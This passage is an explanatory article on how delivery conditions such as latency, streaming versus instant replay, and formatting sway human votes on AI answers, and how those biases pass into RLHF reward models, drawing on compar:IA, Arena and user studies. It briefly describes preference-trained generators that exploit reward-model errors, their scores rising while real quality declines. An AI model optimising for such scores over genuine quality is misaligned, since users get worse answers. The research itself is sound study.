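# How Latency, Display and Device Change Human Judgments of AI Answers and the Reward Models Trained on Them

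## How human judgments of displayed answers become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as whether an explanation is clear or a tone is right. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, a second model that can score any answer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

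The raters in the second step read answers on a screen or hear them through a voice assistant's speaker. An answer may arrive quickly or slowly, all at once or piece by piece, and its tables may be drawn properly or left as rows of text and vertical bars. An *interface condition* is any feature of how an answer reaches the rater that is not part of its words. The rater experiences both the words and the interface conditions, while the reward model usually receives only the prompt and the words.

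### From a prompt to a vote

Much of the public evidence comes from blind voting sites, also known as arenas. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the site that set the pattern, now called Arena. A visitor types any question, two unnamed language models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The visitor can also choose "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a model's reputation cannot sway the vote. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes.

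The French government runs a similar site, compar:IA, mainly to collect preferences in French. By February 2026 it had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, *compar:IA*, 2026). Visitors need no account and receive no payment, and many come through schools and universities. The site's source code is public, so researchers know a good deal about what voters saw.

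Suppose a visitor to compar:IA asks for the causes of the French Revolution. According to *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), neither answer appears until both models have begun to answer. The two answers then stream side by side, meaning that each is displayed as its text arrives. If one model is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate working before it replies, the working appears in a panel above its answer. A quarter of the answers on the site finish within about 9 seconds and another quarter take more than 39, so one answer can be finished while the other is still streaming.

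The visitor reads or skims the two answers, may ask both models a follow-up question, and votes. The visitor can pick one answer, which is called a *decisive vote*, or declare the two equal. Visitors can also give reasons by adding tags such as "complete", "superficial" or "incorrect".

According to Lambert, professional raters produce most of the preference data behind the best-known models, and companies also ask their own users to choose between two answers during ordinary use. Companies publish very little of this data and describe how they collected even less of it. Voting sites therefore supply much of the evidence, although their visitors and pages may differ from the raters and interfaces of a paid labeling operation.

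### From a vote to a preference label

A person's visit leaves behind a *preference label*, a record of which of two answers the person preferred, or that the two tied. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes unusually clearly what such a record can contain. In the study, ten AI agents each trained an assistant, and people compared the assistants blind. Each agent then received the comparisons that involved its own assistant, between 213 and 276 of them, for further training. Each record held the questions, both answers, and the vote, and marked conversations in which the models could search the web. An agent could count the words in every answer, but the paper lists no entry for waiting time, display speed, or the screen used.

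compar:IA keeps more. Since February 2025 its published data have included the time from the server's request to the last piece of each answer, and they also flag answers that came from storage. These are measurements at the server, though, and they leave out the journey to the visitor's browser. They also help a reward model only if its developers choose to feed them in, which the standard recipe does not do.

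Some of the judgment is also lost. Lambert gives the example of early work at the AI company Anthropic, where raters marked on an eight-point scale how strongly they preferred one answer, but the reward model's training used only which answer they preferred. Analysts also disagree about how to treat ties. Huang and colleagues count a tie as half a win for each side when they rate models, whereas Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, drop ties from their analysis of compar:IA votes.

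A label also doesn't show whether the chosen answer was good. Both answers may be wrong, and the label records only that one of them looked better to this person on this page.

### From labels to scores

The usual bridge from labels to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a rule from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into ratings. Each answer has a score *r*, and the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

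```
P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))
```

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability, so if a slow connection makes both answers equally annoying, the vote between them cannot reveal the annoyance.

Voting sites use the formula to give one score to each competing language model, as Chiang and colleagues do. A reward model applies it to single answers. To build one, Lambert explains, developers take a language model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of a text into one number. They run it on the prompt with the chosen answer, run it again on the same prompt with the rejected answer, and compute a loss, a measure of error that training tries to make small:

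```
loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)
```

The loss is close to zero when the chosen answer scores far above the rejected one, and it grows when the rejected answer scores higher. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss over all the labels, usually in a single pass through the data, because repeated passes can lead the model to memorize particular examples.

A result from Chen and colleagues supplies numbers for an example. compar:IA sometimes answered a repeated prompt with a *replay*, a stored earlier answer that filled the screen almost at once. The same stored text had therefore reached some visitors as a stream and others as a replay. Averaged over 265 such texts, the streamed version won 57% of its decisive votes. Now treat the 57% as the rate at which one answer beats one fixed opponent (a simplification, since the real votes involved many texts and many opponents).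 The formula then runs backwards:

```
r_A − r_B = ln(0.57 / 0.43) ≈ 0.28
```

Training moves the model toward this gap of 0.28 because it gives the lowest average loss. In a hundred votes, the loss is 0.56 for each of the 57 wins and 0.84 for each of the 43 defeats, which averages 0.683. With a gap of zero, the loss is 0.693 on every vote. With a gap of 1, the average rises to 0.743 because the model is overconfident and its loss is large whenever the weaker answer wins.

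When the site replayed the same texts, they won 29% of their decisive votes, which by the same arithmetic gives a gap of ln(0.29 / 0.71), or about −0.90. Voters had slightly favored these answers before and now clearly disfavored them, but a reward model that receives only the prompt and the text has to give each answer the same score in both cases.

Arena's own work shows that large current models follow this design. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million public votes between computer-generated images. The model scores each image in a comparison separately. It takes a fixed instruction, the prompt and the image, and returns a single Bradley–Terry score. Lambert describes the same construction for text.

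### From scores to a trained model

The preference score then becomes a training target. Ban and colleagues had an image generator produce 24 pictures for each prompt, scored them, and adjusted the generator toward the higher-scoring ones. Their full recipe combined the preference score with other signals, and with it one generator, FLUX.2-dev, gained 69 points on Arena's public ranking. Training on the preference score alone worked much less well. The score kept rising, but the actual quality of the pictures soon leveled off and then declined.

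Small errors in a reward model matter mainly because training searches for outputs that score well, and it will find the ones that score well by mistake. Developers can skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, a method called direct preference optimization. These pairs come from the same labels, so they also lack a record of the interface conditions.

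### Properties of the text and conditions of the interface

Some of what sways voters besides an answer's substance, such as formatting, is present in the text. Zilinskas and colleagues measured formatting by searching compar:IA answers for the characters used in Markdown, the plain-text notation that most chatbots use for formatting. Number signs at the start of a line mark a header, pairs of asterisks mark bold type, and hyphens or numbers mark list items. Across 137,113 decisive votes, an answer with one standard deviation more bold than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, after adjustment for which models wrote the answers and for the other formatting features. In a smaller set of votes with complete measurements, the figure was 11% after further adjustment for length and several measures of language.

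A reward model receives all of these characters and can learn to score answers higher for them. It may sometimes learn little else. One agent in the study by Huang and colleagues built a reward model that, by the agent's own measurement, agreed with people's votes about as well as answer length alone did.

Bold *type* is a different matter from asterisks. The asterisks are in the text. The heavy letters exist only if the software on the rater's side turns the one into the other, a step known as rendering. The same distinction runs through most of what a rater notices:

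| In the text | In the interface |
|---|---|
| Number of words | Time to first token (the delay before the first piece of the answer), pace of streaming, how much fits on the screen |
| Markdown characters | Bold type and drawn tables, or raw symbols |
| Program code | A listing to read, or a running program to try |
| Wording | Words on a page, or words from a speaker |
| Order of the points within an answer | Two answers side by side, or one after the other |

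Anyone with the stored answers can measure the features in the left column and correct for them, even years later. Arena has done this by default since May 2025, using an adjustment for length and formatting that it calls style control. Correcting for the features in the right column is possible only if someone recorded the conditions at the time.

Interface conditions and properties of the text also vary together, which makes their effects hard to separate afterwards. In logs of everyday ChatGPT use, Chen and colleagues found that a reply twice as long took roughly one and a half times as long to arrive. If raters dislike waiting, their votes will count against long answers, and a reward model that receives no timings may learn that length itself is bad. *Confounding* is a misleading association like this one, which arises because an interface condition and a property of the text vary together.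 Termignon and colleagues listed answer style and response speed as separate possible biases in their data. They expected faster answers to gain from their speed, but the opposite happened with the replayed texts.

Whether an effect of delivery counts as an error depends on what the score is meant to measure. Chen and colleagues argue that delivery distorts a public ranking meant to measure the text, but is a legitimate part of one meant to measure the service a user experiences. The case for calling it a distortion is stronger for a reward model, because the language model being trained controls only its words. Product teams decide how fast those words appear and on what device, and they can change those decisions after training ends.

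### What remains to be established

Researchers have rarely studied interfaces systematically as a source of error in preference data. Lambert calls interface design more of an art than a science and writes that it is "not well-studied how subtle changes in the interface impact" how people interact with a model. For example, people want faster answers, but since reasoning models arrived, they may think a model less intelligent if it replies too fast. Lambert also lists how to measure a user interface's influence on preference data as an open problem.

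Experiments on people can test whether, and by how much, judgments of an answer change when its words stay the same but its delivery changes. They can't establish whether a reward model trained on those judgments will then rank answers incorrectly when they reach users in some other way. This failure is called *misgeneralization*, a systematic misranking of answers in a setting that differs from the one in which the labels were collected. A reward model might keep the same ranking despite a large shift in human judgment if the shift affected good and bad answers equally, while a much smaller shift could seriously distort the ranking if it always affected the same kind of answer.

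## Answers that appear at once and answers that unfold on screen

In March 2026 the developers of compar:IA began storing answers to avoid paying twice for a model to answer the same question. A server fault then made the stored answers appear in full almost at once. Chen and colleagues used the fault as an experiment, which provides the strongest evidence so far that delivery alone can change a vote.

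compar:IA opened to the public in October 2024. The French Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate run it together, and by February 2026 it offered 104 models and had received more than 300,000 visitors, as Termignon and colleagues report. Besides voting, visitors can give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a single answer, which is useful here because it doesn't force a comparison.

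### How the site chose between a stored and a fresh answer

The store kept up to five recent answers for each combination of a model and an opening prompt, and dropped them once the combination had gone unused for 48 hours. When a visitor sent a prompt, the server drew a random number for each of the two models to decide, with a fixed probability, whether to check the store. If it checked and found a match, it replayed one of the stored answers. Otherwise it requested a fresh answer from the model and stored it. Two visitors who asked the same model for the capital of France on the same afternoon could therefore have their answers delivered differently by chance, one from the store and the other fresh from the model.

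The developers wanted a replayed answer to look like any other. Their code cut a long stored text into about fifteen pieces and paused for 0.2 seconds after each, so the replay would have taken roughly three seconds. But the server read both answers in a comparison together and stopped waiting for one as soon as the other produced text. Each new piece of a fresh answer therefore cut short a pause in the replay beside it. The median replay took 0.3 seconds, and three quarters of replays took 1.1 seconds or less. The median fresh answer to the same set of prompts took 4.3 seconds. The developers merged a fix in October 2026.

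Both sides began displaying at the same time, but a replay appeared in full immediately, while text was usually still arriving on the other side. If the replay came from a reasoning model, its stored reasoning also appeared all at once.

### Whether the draw was fair

The public data flag the replays but not the other answers that could have been replays. Chen and colleagues identified these from the logs, counting an answer as eligible if the same model had already answered the same prompt and that pairing of model and prompt had been used in the previous 48 hours. Between March 16 and May 18, 2026, they found 11,699 eligible answers to 1,077 different prompts. Replays made up 42% of these until April 5 and 74% afterwards, probably because the developers raised the probability of a replay. The analysis therefore adjusts for the week.

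Several checks suggest that chance decided the delivery. In the public data, 93% of replays match an earlier fresh answer from the same model word for word. For the same model and prompt, replayed answers were only 1.3% longer than fresh ones, and the two groups hardly differed in time of day, the visitor's experience with the site or the side of the screen. The largest imbalance was in the reasoning text, which was 4.7% longer for replays. The groups were less alike across different prompts (for example, replays came from somewhat smaller models), so the main estimate compares answers to the same prompt.

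That estimate comes from a regression, which in simplified form is:

```
W = β × (R_left − R_right) + adjustments + error
```

*W* is 1 if the left-hand answer won a decisive vote and 0 if it lost. Each *R* is 1 if the answer on its side was a replay and 0 if it was fresh. The bracket is 1 when only the left answer was a replay, −1 when only the right one was, and 0 when both were replays or both were fresh. The adjustments set a separate baseline for each prompt, each pair of models, and each combination of week and eligible sides. After these adjustments, β is the change in an answer's chance of winning when the site replays it.

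### The size of the penalty

A replay lowered an answer's chance of winning a decisive vote by 25.8 percentage points. This estimate is based on 1,005 votes, with a standard error of 4.4 points and a 95% interval of about 17 to 34. Other versions of the regression on the same votes gave losses between 23.7 and 26.2 points. The replay penalty was nearly twice the advantage associated with length on the same site, where an answer about 2.7 times as long as its rival won 13.9 points more often.

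The simplest count shows the same pattern. Replays won 22% of the 474 decisive votes between a replay and a fresh answer. When both answers had gone through the draw, the left-hand one won 50% of the time if both were fresh and 49% if both were replays, as expected if only the delivery had changed.

Wording can't explain the gap, because the same 265 texts won 57% of the time as streams and 29% as replays. They appeared 310 times as streams and 334 times as replays, so most had only one or two votes in each form, and the percentages are meaningful only as averages. The comparison also isn't fully random, because a text has to appear fresh before it can be replayed. But for 44 of the texts, every appearance had gone through the random draw, and the replay penalty was 28.2 points, with a standard error of 9.1.

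Voters explained these choices as if they were about the content, though the texts were identical. A replay was 23.2 points less likely to be tagged "complete", 12.2 points more likely to be tagged "superficial" and 7.0 points more likely to be tagged "incorrect". The last difference is large relative to how often voters used "incorrect", which was in only about 6% of cases. But the tags don't establish that anyone came to doubt a particular fact. They are optional and voters choose them along with the vote, so a voter who already disliked an answer may have picked a reason that sounded respectable.

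The penalty for replays was still 24.7 points without the prompts that depend on time or current events, such as questions about today's date, where outdated answers might have hurt replays. Among streamed answers, the slower one did not win more often, so voters were not simply favoring whichever answer finished last.

### Who voted

Users choose whether to cast a decisive vote, so the win rates could mislead if replays led people to vote who would otherwise have left without voting, or turned ties into defeats. Across all eligible answers, replays had no detectable effect on the share of conversations without a final vote or the share of ties. They lowered the share of conversations that an answer won by 1.5 percentage points, from 11.2%, and raised the share that it lost by 2.3 points, from 11.0%. These numbers are small mainly because more than 60% of the conversations had no final vote.

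Chen and colleagues also calculated Lee bounds, which show how far the extra voters could distort a result in the worst case, using conversations in which exactly one answer was eligible. A decisive vote followed 32.2% of the replays and 29.0% of the fresh answers, so about a tenth of the votes on replays may have come from people whom the replay prompted to vote. These people can't be identified, but removing them would lower the replay's win rate from 20.6% to about 12% if they all voted for it, or raise it to about 23% if they all voted against it. Fresh answers in these conversations won 51.7%. The published bounds on the replay penalty are 28.9 and 39.6 points, and allowing for sampling error extends the lower end to 20.3. The method assumes that a replay never encourages some people to vote while discouraging others.

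Among people who voted, 36.1% declared the answers equal, and a replay on one side lowered that figure by 9.8 points. Some visitors who would otherwise have called a tie apparently chose based on how the answers were delivered. If a tie counts as half a win, the penalty falls to 15.9 points, which may be the better number for anyone who keeps ties in a training set.

### With and without a stream alongside

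Part of the penalty on a block of text could come from contrast with an answer unfolding next to it. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can be used to test this because each applies to a single answer, whereas in votes a penalty on both answers cancels out.

When both answers were fresh, 5.6% of answers received a thumbs-up. The rate was 3.0 points lower for a replay beside a fresh answer and 1.4 points lower for a replay beside another replay, each with a standard error of 0.5. The thumbs-down rate rose from 1.5% by 2.1 and 0.9 points, respectively. Contrast with a streamed answer therefore accounts for perhaps half of the effect on thumbs, and visitors disliked instant answers even when neither answer was streamed.

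The penalty may also grow with length. It was 19.1 points when the two answers averaged under 300 characters, 33.8 points between 300 and 1,500, and 48.1 points above that. The evidence is weak, however, because the standard errors for the short and medium groups are 10.0 and 13.5, and a direct test found no reliable trend with the answer's expected length.

### Inferred effort and the labor illusion

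Chen and colleagues consider two main explanations, and the votes are compatible with both. Readers may infer from an unfolding answer that the model worked on it, and give it credit for the work. Text may also be easier to read as it unfolds, while readers may skim an answer that appears all at once or take it for a stock reply.

The idea that people give credit for visible work comes largely from *The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011). Buell and Norton built a mock travel website and had 266 people search for the same flights. Some got results instantly. The others waited 10 to 60 seconds with a progress bar, and half of them also saw a changing list of the sites being searched and the fares found so far. Everyone got the same results. On a seven-point scale, people who saw the work rated the service's value at 5.36 on average, compared with 4.96 for those who saw only the bar. In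 both groups, ratings tended to fall as the wait grew.

A second experiment came closer to an arena vote. Each of 118 people used two competing sites, one instant and one slow, and chose between them. When the slow site showed its work, 62% preferred it after a wait of 30 seconds and 63% after a minute. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% preferred it after 30 seconds and 23% after a minute.

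In their third experiment, Buell and Norton looked for the mechanism. People who had watched the site work thought it had made more effort, felt more grateful to it, and valued it more. A statistical model in which perceived effort increased gratitude, and gratitude increased value, fitted the ratings well. But people gave all these ratings in one questionnaire after the search, so the order of the steps is partly an assumption. In a fourth experiment, the site searched either 3 or 36 other sites. People noticed the difference, but it had no reliable effect on how much they valued the service.

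The results support the effort explanation less directly than the name "labor illusion" suggests. The largest differences were between a wait with a display and a wait without one. The display had a smaller advantage over instant results, which are the closer equivalent of a replay. In the third experiment, the average rating was 5.13 for the 30-second display, 4.76 for the plain instant service, and 3.82 for a 30-second wait with nothing to watch.

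In the fifth experiment, a mock dating site showed 280 people a "perfect match" with an attractive, average or unattractive photograph. When the photograph was attractive, people who had watched the site work for 15 seconds rated it 4.06, against 3.34 for instant results, a marginally significant difference. When the photograph was unattractive, people who had watched the site work rated it lower, at 2.47 against 3.24. If the same is true of AI answers, streaming should help good answers and hurt bad ones, which would matter more for a reward model than a uniform bonus. Chen and colleagues break the penalty down by answer length but not by quality.

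Other evidence on effort is mixed. *Watching AI Think* (2026) tested chatbots with a visible thinking display. Participants commonly described the thinking time as a sign of effort, and some felt that the chatbot was pausing to understand them. But they were reacting to a display before the answer, not to the answer unfolding on screen. The broader claim that people use effort to judge quality goes back to a 2004 paper by Kruger and colleagues, and later researchers had trouble replicating it. FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in a public record of replications, reports that a 2023 project confirmed one of the two original experiments it repeated. The project's first attempt at the other failed, and a revised attempt gave mixed results.

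### Easier reading and the speed of text

Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, tested text speed by asking 297 people to imagine writing a story or a business document with an AI tool. For each of ten passages, participants clicked a button to add an AI continuation, which appeared character by character in one of five styles. Three styles ran forwards, at 160, 600 and 6,000 words a minute. The other two ran at 600 words a minute, but one began with the last character and the other inserted characters in random order. The researchers assigned texts to styles at random and expected no difference in how people judged the quality of the writing.

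There was a small one. Average ratings, on scales from −2 to 2, were:

| Style | Quality of the text | Comfort of reading |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards, 160 words a minute | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Forwards, 600 words a minute | 0.96 | 1.09 |
| Forwards, 6,000 words a minute | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Backwards, 600 words a minute | 0.67 | −0.10 |
| Random order, 600 words a minute | 0.61 | −0.31 |

People rated both quality and comfort highest when text appeared at 600 words a minute, a little faster than most people read. The effect of display style, measured by partial eta squared, was 0.19 for comfort and only 0.02 for quality, even with the two deliberately awkward styles included. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for once the other factors in the analysis are set aside.

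These results fit the reading explanation fairly well. Many participants wrote that they read along as the text appeared and liked a speed they could keep up with. Zhou and colleagues also cite an older experiment on computer terminals, in which people understood text better at 30 characters a second than at 15 or 960. But some comments seem to fit the inferred-effort explanation better. One participant enjoyed the slow version because it gave "an illusion that the computer is using more power". Another complained that the faster versions lacked depth, although texts were assigned to speeds at random.

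The reading explanation fits commercial chatbots poorly, because they usually stream faster than anyone reads. In *Streaming, Fast and Slow* (2025), crowdworkers adjusted the speed of a stream, which started at 3 to 8 words a second, until it felt comfortable. The paper puts the average output of OpenAI's GPT-4o at about 45 words a second, or 2,700 a minute. compar:IA was slower, with a typical answer of about 1,750 characters taking 20 seconds, including the initial wait. That is somewhat under 900 words a minute, a pace at which a quick reader could skim.

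### Why the votes moved so much more than the ratings

Text shown at 600 words a minute was rated 0.14 of a point higher for quality than text shown at 6,000, a gap of about a sixth of a standard deviation. If one rating were drawn at random from each condition, the slower text would come out ahead roughly 55% of the time. On compar:IA, fresh answers beat replays in 78% of decisive votes.

The task probably explains more of the difference than the speeds do, since at 6,000 words a minute a 70-word paragraph appears in 0.7 seconds, which is close to a replay. Zhou and colleagues showed one text at a time, told people to read it and asked for a rating only after the last character had appeared. Visitors to compar:IA saw two answers together and could vote whenever they liked, and Termignon and colleagues suspect that some of them never read both carefully. When two answers to a simple question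 are almost equally good, even a slight preference for how one is displayed can decide the vote, and leaving out ties makes the margin look larger. This account fits the drop in ties when one answer was a replay and the larger effect on thumbs when a stream was running alongside.

The 25.8 points therefore measure how often delivery decided a choice, not how much worse a replayed answer seemed. How often that happens depends on how close the two answers were to begin with, so the number would probably be smaller for pairs in which one answer is plainly better. Preference training uses choices, so this larger number is still the relevant one for labels collected this way.

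### Separating the two explanations

Chen and colleagues propose an experiment in which everyone would see the same answer over the same total time, but the text would unfold at a readable pace for some readers and arrive mostly in a burst at the end for others. Half of each group would learn beforehand that software sets the pace, regardless of how hard the model worked. If the preference for unfolding text weakens among these readers, while they find the text just as comfortable to read, inferred effort is the likely cause. If the preference survives, the likely cause is easier reading. Before asking for any overall opinion, the researchers would also ask readers how likely a specific, checkable claim is to be correct. This would test whether delivery changes beliefs or only the reasons people give.

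The notice about the software is the weak point, because it may do little to change readers' sense that someone is working hard. Buell and Norton's participants could say how much work a site had done, but the amount barely affected how they valued the site. A preference that persisted despite the notice could still come from an impression of effort that readers knew to be false. Asking readers how much effort they perceived, as Buell and Norton did, would help detect this.

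Readers don't need help following a single sentence, so a clear penalty for very short answers would support the inferred-effort explanation. But the estimate for answers under 300 characters has a 95% interval from roughly zero to 39 points, which is too wide to settle the question.

### How far the result reaches

The draw could only affect prompts that several people had sent. One of these prompts accounts for 19% of the eligible answers, and the ten most common account for 62%. The typical eligible prompt was about 45 characters long. The votes are less lopsided than this suggests, because more than half of them concerned pairs of answers that averaged over 1,500 characters, and removing the prompt with the most votes left a penalty of 24.3 points. Still, many visitors were probably doing an exercise someone else had set, and they may have cared less about the answer than people with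 their own questions.

The site's users are also unusual. About 89% of its data is in French, and Termignon and colleagues expected more than 1.5 million students to use it in 2026 through a single national program on digital skills. Paid raters with written guidelines and time to read might react less to delivery, or they might skim just as much.

Finally, a replay changed several conditions at once. The text arrived faster, didn't visibly unfold, and left the reader less time to follow it before it was complete. The experiment therefore can't show how slow a replay has to be before the penalty disappears, or whether the three seconds the developers intended would have been enough. Their October fix lets each answer run at its own pace, so the votes cast since then may provide some early evidence on these questions.

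## How long the reader waits

A replay on compar:IA removed almost the whole wait, but most readers have to wait for an AI's answer. Researchers have variously reported that a longer wait makes an AI's output seem better, worse or no different. They lengthened different parts of the wait, however, and asked people different questions afterwards.

### The parts of a wait

A wait begins with the time to first token, before any text appears (a token is a word or part of a word). After that, the pace of writing determines how long the rest takes:

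```
total time = time to first token + (number of tokens ÷ tokens per second)
```

If a 400-token answer (about 300 words) starts after 2 seconds and runs at 25 tokens a second, it is complete after 18 seconds. The total rises to 36 seconds if the start is delayed to 20 seconds, or if the answer still starts after 2 seconds but runs at just under 12 tokens a second. These two slow answers look the same in a log that records only total time, but readers can tell them apart because they look at an empty window for 20 seconds with the first and start reading after 2 seconds with the second.

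### A late first word

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) varied only the time to first token. Their analysis covers 240 adults in the United States who used AI assistants at least once a month. Each person completed three short tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4o. About half the participants produced new material, such as a slogan, and the others gave advice, such as to a friend who wanted to become a full-time artist.

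Each participant was randomly assigned a delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before every answer began. The text then always appeared at 25 tokens a second. During the delay, participants saw a pulsing cursor but no message about thinking or progress. After the last task, they judged the assistant's answers as a whole by rating their agreement with seven statements on a seven-point scale.

Average ratings for thoughtfulness were 5.76 after a 2-second wait, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. Average usefulness ratings rose from 6.19 at 2 seconds to 6.44 at 9, but ratings at 20 seconds did not differ reliably from either. The delay had no detectable effect on the other five ratings (clarity, relevance, understanding of the task, trustworthiness and whether the answers met expectations). It also had no detectable effect on how many prompts people sent, how much text they copied, how often they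 started new chats, or how much effort and frustration they reported.

Thoughtfulness ratings were about a third of a standard deviation higher at 9 seconds than at 2. A randomly chosen rating from the nine-second group would be higher than one from the two-second group roughly 59% of the time. The evidence for the gain in usefulness is weaker. With seven ratings, one or two may differ by chance, and a standard correction for this lowers the p-value threshold to about 0.007. Thoughtfulness is right at that threshold, and usefulness, at 0.028, misses it.

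In the 2-second group, 27% of people said they had noticed a delay, compared with 66% at 9 seconds and 82% at 20 seconds. When Tan and colleagues asked the 140 people who had noticed a delay how it affected them, 63 described little or no effect and 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. About one in seven suspected a technical problem, mostly after the longest waits.

Participants didn't all see the same answers, because GPT-4o wrote each one live in response to whatever the participant had typed. New York University's student newspaper, WSN, was therefore wrong to report that people preferred slower answers "despite identical output across conditions". Random assignment should still make the answers equally good on average, as long as the delay doesn't change the prompts. But twelve participants described adapting to the delay, for example by putting more information into a single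 prompt, which can produce a better answer. Seven of them were in the 20-second group, too few to account for much of the difference. To raise the average of that 81-person group by 0.35 on their own, each would have had to rate thoughtfulness about four points higher.

A larger concern is that Tan and colleagues excluded 63 people, about a fifth of those with usable logs, because their typical delay exceeded the target by more than 20%. This rule allowed 0.4 seconds of slack in the two-second group and 4 seconds in the 20-second group, so a slow connection was probably much more likely to disqualify someone in the two-second group. If people with slow connections also give different ratings, the groups were no longer fully comparable.

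### A busy provider as a natural experiment

SEAL Showdown, a voting site run by Scale AI, reports an association between loading time and votes. Confounding affects associations like this one because nobody assigns the delays in ordinary use. Chen and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the wait with an instrumental variable, something that changes the wait but has no other connection to the outcome.

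Their instrument was congestion. Suppose one company's servers are overloaded on a Tuesday. Every answer from its model then arrives late, including short answers to easy questions, for reasons that have nothing to do with the visitor. compar:IA's own server added to these delays, because until October 2026 a slow provider could hold up everyone else's requests. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each model and month, estimate how long an answer normally takes, given how much text and reasoning it contains. An answer's *slowness* is how far its actual time departs from this estimate, on a logarithmic scale.
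2. Average the slowness of the same model's answers to other visitors on the same day. This average measures congestion.
3. Compare models on the same day, and use only the part of each answer's slowness that congestion predicts.

Congestion is a good predictor of how long a visitor waits. When a model's answers to other visitors took 10% longer than usual, its answer to a given visitor took nearly 10% longer too.

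The method assumes that congestion is unrelated to who visits and what they ask, and that it affects visitors only through the wait. The first assumption looks reasonable, since on congested days prompts were not longer, visitors were not more experienced, and topics hardly changed. The second is less secure, because models wrote somewhat less reasoning text on congested days and an overloaded server can also slow the rest of the page.

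In 80,205 decisive votes between streamed answers, the slower answer had no detectable advantage or disadvantage. The congestion-based estimate is that doubling the wait lowers an answer's win rate by 2.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 5.4-point loss to a 1.4-point gain. That interval excludes a large advantage for slower answers but not a moderate disadvantage. A version of the analysis that ignores which model was on the left gives a loss of about 4.6 points, with a standard error of 2.2.

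This result is compatible with the gain in thoughtfulness that Tan and colleagues found, because compar:IA shows neither answer until both models have begun. When one model starts late, the visitor waits equally long for both answers, so a late first word can hardly affect the vote. The answers can then differ only in how fast their text arrives and when it finishes. If congestion mainly delays the first token, much of the measured slowness affected both answers equally, and slower writing could matter more than the estimate suggests.

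### Delays that cancel out

The same thing happens whenever something slows both answers, because an equal penalty on each cancels out in the Bradley–Terry formula. Collecting more votes doesn't help, because none of them reflect any annoyance at the wait.

The effect of the wait cancels out exactly only if it lowers people's opinion of both answers by the same amount. After a long delay, people might lose patience with long answers in particular, or skim both and choose the one with the clearer layout. A shared delay would then change which answer wins, although the vote would still not measure how much people minded the wait.

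Thumbs ratings avoid this cancellation. On compar:IA, slower answers got slightly fewer thumbs-up and slightly more thumbs-down. An answer also got more thumbs-up when the one beside it was slow. Chen and colleagues suggest that visitors reacted to the finished answer while they waited for the other. Delay can therefore affect whether people rate an answer, as well as what they think of it.

### Whether people ask again

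On compar:IA, visitors asked a second question in 23% of the 324,029 conversations that Chen and colleagues analyzed. The chance of a second question fell by about 1.3 percentage points for each doubling of the wait. The congestion-based estimate is almost the same, at 1.4 points, but much less certain, with a standard error of 0.7.

Most of the loss in follow-up questions came from very long waits. The researchers divided the conversations into ten equal groups by slowness. In the fastest eight groups, where median waits ranged from 10 to 40 seconds, the rate of follow-up questions hardly varied. It was 0.9 points lower in the ninth group, with a median wait of 55 seconds, and 3.6 points lower in the slowest, with a median of 111 seconds. However, this breakdown comes from ordinary comparisons of slower and faster conversations, not from changes in the wait caused by congestion. Those changes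 were typically only about 10%, so they provide little direct evidence about two-minute waits.

Chen and colleagues then studied WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that offered free ChatGPT access in exchange for permission to record the chats. They analyzed 4,378,514 replies from April 2023 to July 2025. Users talked to one model at a time and gave no ratings, so the only outcome is whether they sent another message. They did so after 39% of replies. The researchers measured congestion by the hour and compared models in use during the same hour.

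The table gives the congestion-based estimates in percentage points per unit of slowness. Each additional unit means the wait is a little under three times as long.

| Replies | Change in the chance of another message | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All replies | −1.8 | 0.7 |
| Later replies in a conversation | −3.6 | 0.9 |
| GPT-3.5 models | −1.9 | 0.2 |
| First replies in a conversation | −1.2 | 1.1 |
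| GPT-4-class models and o1 | +1.3 | 1.4 |
| Users in the United States | +1.4 | 1.8 |

The overall result depends mainly on later replies and on the GPT-3.5 models, the oldest in the data. For first replies, newer models and American users, the estimates are too imprecise to show whether waiting had any effect. The pattern across waits also differs from compar:IA's. On WildChat, where the median reply took only 6 seconds, most of the drop came between the fastest tenth of replies and the next-fastest tenth.

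People may also stop asking questions because the answer told them everything they needed. A missing follow-up question is a sign that the wait discouraged them from asking, but it doesn't measure dissatisfaction.

In an older study of search engines, people acted on a delay that their ratings didn't reflect. *User Preference and Search Engine Latency*, by Brutlag, Hutchinson and Stone, describes a 2007 experiment at Google in which forty people used two mock search engines. One returned results in a quarter of a second, and the other took between 2 and 5 seconds, depending on the participant. Ratings of satisfaction and preference showed no reliable link to the delay. But when people could choose freely at the end, those whose slow engine took 5 seconds chose the fast one more often. Brutlag and colleagues estimate that someone with no prior preference would have an 81% chance of choosing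 it, but the figure is rough because only eight people tested that delay.

### Judging the answer and judging the experience

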